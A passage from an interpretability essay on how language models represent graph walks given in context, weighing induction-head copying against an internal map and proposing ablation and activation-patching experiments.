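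The explanation for this is that previous-token heads mix each word's activation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Averaged over many steps, each word's activation then includes something from all its neighbours. A ring of 16 words makes the arithmetic simple. Give each word its own perpendicular vector $e_i$ of length 1, so that every pair of words is equally far apart, and add the average of its two neighbours:

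$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \tfrac12\,(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1})$$

| Steps apart on the ring | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 or more | 2 | 3 |

Neighbours have moved closer together and all other pairs further apart, although the calculation uses no map. When Arditi applied the same rule to random vectors for the 16 words of the grid, PCA recovered the grid. However, neighbour mixing doesn't fully explain the geometry, because real heads transform what they copy and are active from the start of the prompt, whereas the grid appears only after many steps.

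Park's team had considered copying and rejected it. They calculated how often a model would be right if it could name a word's neighbours after seeing the word once. With $n$ words and $l$ steps, and treating each step as a random draw, this is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

For 16 words, perfect copying would give 96% after 50 steps, but Llama takes about a thousand steps to reach 90%, so it isn't copying perfectly. It could still be using an induction circuit, which might need to see a step many times before it outweighs the words' usual associations. Induction heads can also handle more than pairs of words. According to *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), other heads give them information about longer sequences of preceding words, so they can copy the successor that fits the context.

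### Is the grid only a by-product?

In a self-published replication, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed the grid and the previous-token heads separately and together. Removing three directions that contained the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the three grid directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that the grid is part of how these heads help the model, not merely a side effect.

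This is evidence that the model uses those directions, but not that it uses them as a map. The directions that best separate the 16 words must also help to identify the current word. Without them, an induction circuit would be less able to match "apple" with earlier occurrences of "apple". Park's intervention has the same ambiguity. Giving the activation for "apple" the coordinates of "opera" may cause later layers to process it as "opera", and an induction circuit would then copy whatever had followed "opera".

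To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where a map and a copying rule lead to different answers.

| Situation | If the model uses a map | If it only copies earlier steps | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads are missing but the grid remains | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls | Falls from about 0.90 to 0.40 |
| Other tokens separate the walk from the answer | The model can still name a neighbour | The current token has no earlier match on the grid | Accuracy drops sharply |
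| The answer is two steps away | The model can find it | Copying one step isn't enough | About 40% at best |
| The grid allows a step that the walk never took | The model considers it possible | The model has nothing to copy | No clean test |

The results for delayed answers and two-step questions come from *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models continued a walk well when it was part of their own response, but did much worse when it was in the user's message, which put formatting tokens between the last word and the answer.

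For the two-step questions, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule that maps each word to the one two places below it. Accuracy on the four-by-four grid was around 40%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three words left after six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another. When the prompt gave every word's coordinates explicitly, some models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models encode the grid but mostly can't use it for anything else. These results favour Arditi's explanation, although a map could also help a model predict the next step of the walk and still be unavailable later.

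Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and a representation of the whole graph operate in parallel. They mixed stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring, both made of the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, both shapes were visible in the average activations, along perpendicular sets of directions. They expected copying to produce a single blended shape. However, they did not apply the neighbour-mixing rule to these walks, and that rule might also separate the shapes if the two layouts are unrelated.

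They also copied the last activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. At layer 30 of 32, this moved the model's preference 98.7% of the way towards the grid. The model then favoured grid steps that had never occurred in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt was 1,400 tokens long and had probably included those steps, so the activation could have contained copied answers. Kowalyshyn and colleagues did not remove any heads. Their normalized version of $E$ rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt got longer, although a closer match to the graph should have lowered it.

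A cleaner test would leave one connection out of the walk, so that "apple" and "bird", for example, are neighbours on the grid but never follow each other in the prompt. After "apple", a model with a usable map should give "bird" more probability than words further away on the grid, while a model that only copies earlier steps should not. The researcher would need to repeat this with many pairs and layouts, in case some words go together for other reasons.

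### Experiments on stored tasks

The corresponding test for a stored task holds the task vector fixed while blocking the pathway it supposedly selects. Suppose researchers find a route that carries information about "big" when the task is antonyms. They insert the antonym vector, check that it stays the same, and replace everything the query sends along that route with values from a prompt about a different adjective. They then repeat this with the comparative vector, blocking the same route.

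If only the antonym task uses the route, blocking it should stop the model from producing "small" but not "bigger". If both tasks use it, blocking it should prevent both answers. If the model still produces both, the route may be unimportant or have a backup. Blocking random routes of the same size would show how much damage comes from the intervention itself.

Another experiment would hold the route fixed and change the vector. Researchers would record the attention weights and which MLP neurons are active in a comparative run, freeze both in all later layers, and then insert the antonym vector. If the vector works only by selecting a route, it should have no effect, and the model should still answer "bigger". If it works by changing the content, the model should answer "small". Freezing could also break the computation for unrelated reasons, so researchers should first check that "big"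 still becomes "bigger" when the frozen values come from a comparative prompt about "tall".

They could also leave the comparative vector in place and impose the attention weights from an antonym run. If the answer became "small", those weights would be enough to produce the antonym even though the stored task was the comparative. The antonym run should use an adjective other than "big", because weights recorded with "big" might already reflect the answer "small".

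These experiments would test whether a task vector selects a pathway, but not whether circuits describe the computation better than features. To compare the two descriptions, researchers could use each to predict the results of the same new interventions. One team would predict the change in logits from the position of the edited activation in representation space, and the other from the components and connections that the edit affects. Both teams would have to make their predictions before running the model and fit the same number of values to earlier data, since a description with more adjustable values could predict better just by fitting that data more closely.
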